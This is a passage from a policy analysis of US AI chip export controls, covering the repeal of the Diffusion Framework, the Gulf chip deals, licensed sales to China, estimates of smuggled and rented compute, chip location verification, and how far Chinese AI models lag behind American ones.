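Nvidia's better argument, which Oracle and Microsoft shared, was that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to China. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* accepts the security standards and asks only for an end to the caps and to the second-class status of friendly countries. A customer planning a data centre needs to know that it can buy more chips in three years, and a cap makes that uncertain even in a country far below its limit.

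*America Last?* (Glueck 2025) sets out Oracle's case for withdrawing the whole rule. Glueck, an Oracle executive vice president, calculated that a cloud company could use up its 25% allowance in three and a half countries at 7% each, leaving nothing for about 140 others. His figure is a worst case, because a company could also spread the 25% across more countries. His complaint about the security standard is harder for BIS to answer. One of the standard's controls requires a data centre to be under US jurisdiction, so no foreign site could fully comply. Oracle also had a financial interest, since it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and Harithas thinks this would probably have broken the 7% limit.

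Malaysia also illustrates the case for the Framework. Harithas cites projections that the country's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 of those megawatts. A Chinese company can train models on chips in leased data centres without smuggling any. Supporters also doubted that China could replace American suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment noted at the time that Huawei did not appear to have built a single data centre abroad with its own advanced chips, and that China could not meet its own demand.

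In early 2025 the supporters had the stronger argument, because buyers had no other source for large orders. That holds only while Chinese chips are scarce. Once they are easier to get, countries that feel mistreated have more reason to switch. Harithas expects some of these countries to build modest AI industries of their own to avoid depending on either the United States or China.

The AI developers viewed the rule more favourably than the chip and cloud companies did. In its March 2025 proposals for the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for an updated rule that would promote American AI abroad while protecting the American lead. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) supports the Framework and proposes three changes: more chips for middle-group countries that secure their data centres and sign agreements against smuggling, a reduced limit for small orders, and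 more money for enforcement. Both companies based their arguments mainly on competition with China. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) is unusual in connecting the rule to catastrophic risk and to a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development.

### A rule that nobody enforced

Most of the Framework's requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce them and would rescind and replace the rule. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, whose text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that BIS still had not formally rescinded it.

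BIS drafted a successor to the Diffusion Framework. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, had asked that any replacement keep most of the computing infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and require strong security at overseas data centres.

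BIS formally removed most of the Framework, including the control on model weights, on November 19, 2026, in a rule mostly about remote access and diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains what the rule removed and what it kept, which was a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS never enforced the weights control, and removed it when models were far more capable than those of January 2025.

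### The Gulf deals

The administration negotiated with individual governments instead of setting general terms. When Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations with American ones, to prevent diversion, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

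The licences that followed were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. That is around 130,000 H100-equivalents per company by Harithas's conversion, well over the Framework's basic cap for a whole country but less than a company with national authorisation could have held by the end of 2026.

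The deals therefore differ from the Framework mainly in their terms, rather than in the quantity of chips. The department said that G42 and Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not publish them, so outsiders cannot compare them with the Framework's rules on audits, staff and model weights, and other countries cannot find out what they would have to do. The UAE's promise to invest in American data centres does not affect whether its own are safe, and few countries could afford to match it.

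As the administration prepared to repeal the Framework, Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that bilateral bargaining would lead Washington either to give away valuable technology for illusory trade concessions or to block exports by accident, because thousands of licence decisions would overwhelm its officials. The Gulf agreements at least show that some states will accept security conditions to get chips, but they do not make the same terms available to every country.

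### Selling to China

US policy on chip sales to China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip designed to stay under the 2023 thresholds, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and commitments. In July, after lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the company said officials had promised to grant the licences. In August it agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Few sales followed, with only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025.

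The H200 is a much more powerful chip. It is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic and has faster memory. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

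The new rule required buyers to screen their own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and applicants to list remote users in China and several other countries. An independent laboratory also had to test every shipment before it left the United States. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, this testing meant bringing them into the United States first, which let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff and avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

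A Chinese company could now qualify for chips that the 2022 rules had been designed to deny it. This conditional access was closer to O'Keefe's model than the embargo was. But the conditions concerned military users, unauthorised access and revenue, so testing its models for dangerous capabilities would not have helped a Chinese developer qualify.

Two bills in Congress would have set different terms. The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have given BIS clearer authority to control exports of AI systems themselves. A House committee approved it, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final text that December.

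### Beijing's countermeasures

At the end of July 2025, about two weeks after the H20 reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they told the largest ones to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. That month the market regulator also issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated antimonopoly law in connection with its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

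Beijing could also use minerals to put pressure on Washington directly. In December 2024, a day after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, closely copying the American foreign direct product rule. It suspended the October measures for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of the month, and the United States suspended a recent expansion of its Entity List in return. This kind of trading is a problem for the fourth premise, because a state has less reason to meet a safety condition if it can get the controls relaxed by threatening a supply chain.

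Beijing rationed the H200. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but in July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US allowed each company up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Chinese firms could thus use American chips abroad while domestic chipmakers kept much of the market at home.

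Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026. On November 17 Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping them and had included none in its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since even at $20,000 each the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the quarter's revenue from licensed sales to China. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sales, or the estimate may be too high. No report of renewed shipments had appeared by the end of November.

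## Whether the controls limit China's compute and AI models

Chips bought legally from American companies provide only about a sixth of the compute that Chinese firms can use. The rest comes from smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips, and chips rented in other countries. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the compute from each source in H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | Median estimate | Range |
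|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms had the use of computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, roughly a seventh of the world total of about 20 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently reached about the same figure by estimating the compute needed to train and run China's models. A reader of the article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China.

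The estimates for legal imports and Chinese chips come largely from company reports. Nobody publishes figures for smuggling, and the big American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk how much compute they rent to Chinese customers.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute, not counting rented chips. Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways, from chips that left legal supply chains and from chips on sale in China.

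Epoch AI based its supply-side estimate on indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025. Two cases account for almost 90% of this total, one involving $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI discounted the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the figure up to 530,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter of all smuggling.

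For sales inside China, it multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer, and got 700,000. Averaging the two simulations gives a combined median of 660,000, which is nearer the higher number because both simulations include a few very large outcomes.

The detection rate is mostly a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

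Nvidia's audit in late 2025 failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's list of alleged cases shrinks by about two fifths. But Grunewald also cites a press report that one intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, and it is unclear how many were Megaspeed's.

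Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on that number, and Epoch AI's model of Chinese sellers follows the CNAS method. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 chips based on news of the Supermicro case alone.

Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A sixfold discrepancy is hard to dismiss, though customs records can disagree for innocent reasons.

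Smuggling is profitable because demand in China is high and selling the chips there is legal. When Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, buyers turned to the black market, and the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of banned chips entered China in about three months. Sellers also vet buyers poorly. In most of the cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need and received them anyway. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an analysis for the research group C4ADS, lists Chinese universities among the likely buyers.

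Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description of the world market, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3% of the global total, but it understates the smuggled share of China's compute. Faisal reports that in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

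### Renting chips abroad

BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed could therefore legally rent Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba, as long as neither Megaspeed nor its parent company was based in China.

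Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, and ChinaTalk's median estimates imply 52%. Most of this compute is rented, though the rented amount is very uncertain. King (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026) expects the compute China owns in 2026 to be less than 5% of the American total, but calculates that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could increase China's supply by over 60%.

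ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of network delays. This seems wrong for a big cluster, since the chips must be close to each other but the customer can be on another continent. Delays would matter if the rented chips were scattered over many small sites. Some are, but the largest single item ChinaTalk lists is a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

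Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips would take four years to train Llama 3.1 405B, but they could run a trained model for many users.

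Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers a single data centre or several that share work as one system. The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese firms above the threshold. Data centres that were already renting to them at that level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to see any effect on China's supply.

The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

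The rule has two weak points. First, a supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the Chinese customers. In US export law that includes awareness of a high probability, but proving it takes investigators. Second, the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which can run on the same chips as language models, so someone would have to check what a customer's chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and because recommendation systems are also a kind of AI, detecting AI training may not show whether the work is exempt.

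BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Its legal basis is still the shipment of chips, because many lawyers doubt that BIS has authority over remote access itself. The Remote Access Security Act would provide that authority. The House passed it on January 12, 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), and the Senate has its own version. The AI Overwatch Act, which is due to join the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill, also addresses remote access and would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Neither measure was law as of December 4.

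### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to catch chips that leave the country to which they were licensed. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

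A signal cannot travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. An owner cannot make a distant chip look close by adding delay, because delay, including that of a slow network, only makes a chip look farther away.

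The test gives only a chip's maximum distance, not its exact location. A slow reply may mean the chip has moved or the network is busy, and a chip that does not reply may be broken, disconnected or smuggled. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key. Most importantly, it does not show who is using the chip, so a server in Johor would pass the test even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

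The Chip Security Act would require such a mechanism on exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the defence bill too. The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose between signals from the chip, periodic audits and other methods. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so an owner could prepare for them. This is a fair criticism, since nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice.

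The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the requirements, says that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software, which makes the claim of infeasibility harder to believe.

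Inspectors under an agreement like O'Keefe's would have to know whether a member was training a dangerous model, not only where its chips are. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones most useful for a treaty, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are the least developed. Published estimates are that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then four more years to reach enough of the chips in use.

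### Chinese-made chips

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips since early 2024 and 650,000 of the newer 910C, which together equal about 700,000 H100s. Chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and smaller firms bring the total to the equivalent of about 904,000 H100s, or 4.5% of the world's compute. A 910C has about three quarters of an H100's arithmetic speed on paper, but outsiders have little evidence of how well it performs in large clusters.

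These totals overstate what Chinese factories can make. TSMC manufactured many of the processors in Huawei's earlier Ascend chips, until it discovered in 2024 that chips it made for another customer were ending up with Huawei. Huawei now relies on SMIC, a Shanghai-based manufacturer that does not publish its output of AI chips. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and produces more defective chips.

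High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the other constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that Huawei could make millions of chips that year but would run short of HBM in 2026. ChinaTalk's later count suggests that the 2025 figure was too high. The three big HBM makers cannot freely sell standalone stacks to China, so Huawei depends on its stockpile and on Chinese memory firms that are still learning to make HBM.

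Nvidia and other critics argue that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by giving Huawei customers that would otherwise buy American chips. Beijing's own restrictions on the H20 and H200 suggest that it wants to protect the domestic market for Chinese chipmakers. But China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the controls began in 2022, and the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019.

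The black market suggests that Huawei does not lack customers, contrary to what the critics' argument assumes. Epoch AI reports that smuggled Nvidia chips can sell for up to about twice the manufacturer's price, even though Nvidia does not service them. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei could supply enough good chips. More demand cannot raise Huawei's output much while SMIC lacks machines and Huawei lacks memory. The chip ban probably makes China more determined to build its own industry, but for now the controls on equipment and memory limit its progress. That may change if Chinese toolmakers catch up. Nobody can observe how the industry would have grown without any controls.

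### What the models show

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that DeepSeek's iPhone app overtook ChatGPT within a week and that many people reconsidered how far behind China was. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months, at a rental cost of $5.6 million. V3 used 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

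DeepSeek showed that good engineering can replace a great deal of compute, which weakens premise 2, but it did not show that compute had stopped mattering. The $5.6 million left out the cost of buying the chips and all earlier research and experiments. V3 was also not a fair test of the controls, because the H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

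In late 2026 Chinese developers were still close behind American ones. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and on December 3 the model ranked first among open-weight models on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that public models are at most a few months behind the frontier is therefore a reasonable guide to China's lag. China is further behind the best American systems, because companies such as Anthropic give their strongest models only to selected organisations or have not released them.

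A lag of a few months is shorter than would be expected from the compute figures. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents and everyone else has about 17 million, the gap is sixfold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, that gap should mean a delay of nine months. If it falls threefold a year, the delay should be 20 months. Without smuggled and rented chips, the gap would be almost fourteenfold and the delays 14 and 29 months. These estimates are rough because no developer puts a whole country's compute into one model. Either algorithms are improving very quickly or Chinese developers gain a lot from distilling American models. They may also have better chips than the averages imply. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, which Moonshot disputes.

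Having fewer chips may limit how widely Chinese companies can use their models more than it limits the models' quality. A company can concentrate its chips on one training run, but it needs many more to serve millions of users or run large numbers of AI agents. Limiting that use gives the United States an advantage in competition with China, but it does little to stop a small group from misusing a model.

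Chinese developers publish many of their best models, and anyone can download them and run them on rented or legally bought hardware. Chip controls do not restrict these users, and neither did the Diffusion Framework's control on model weights. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Removing this material probably did more to limit misuse of the model than the chip controls did, but the model is still far better at hacking than the previous version, which scored 33%.
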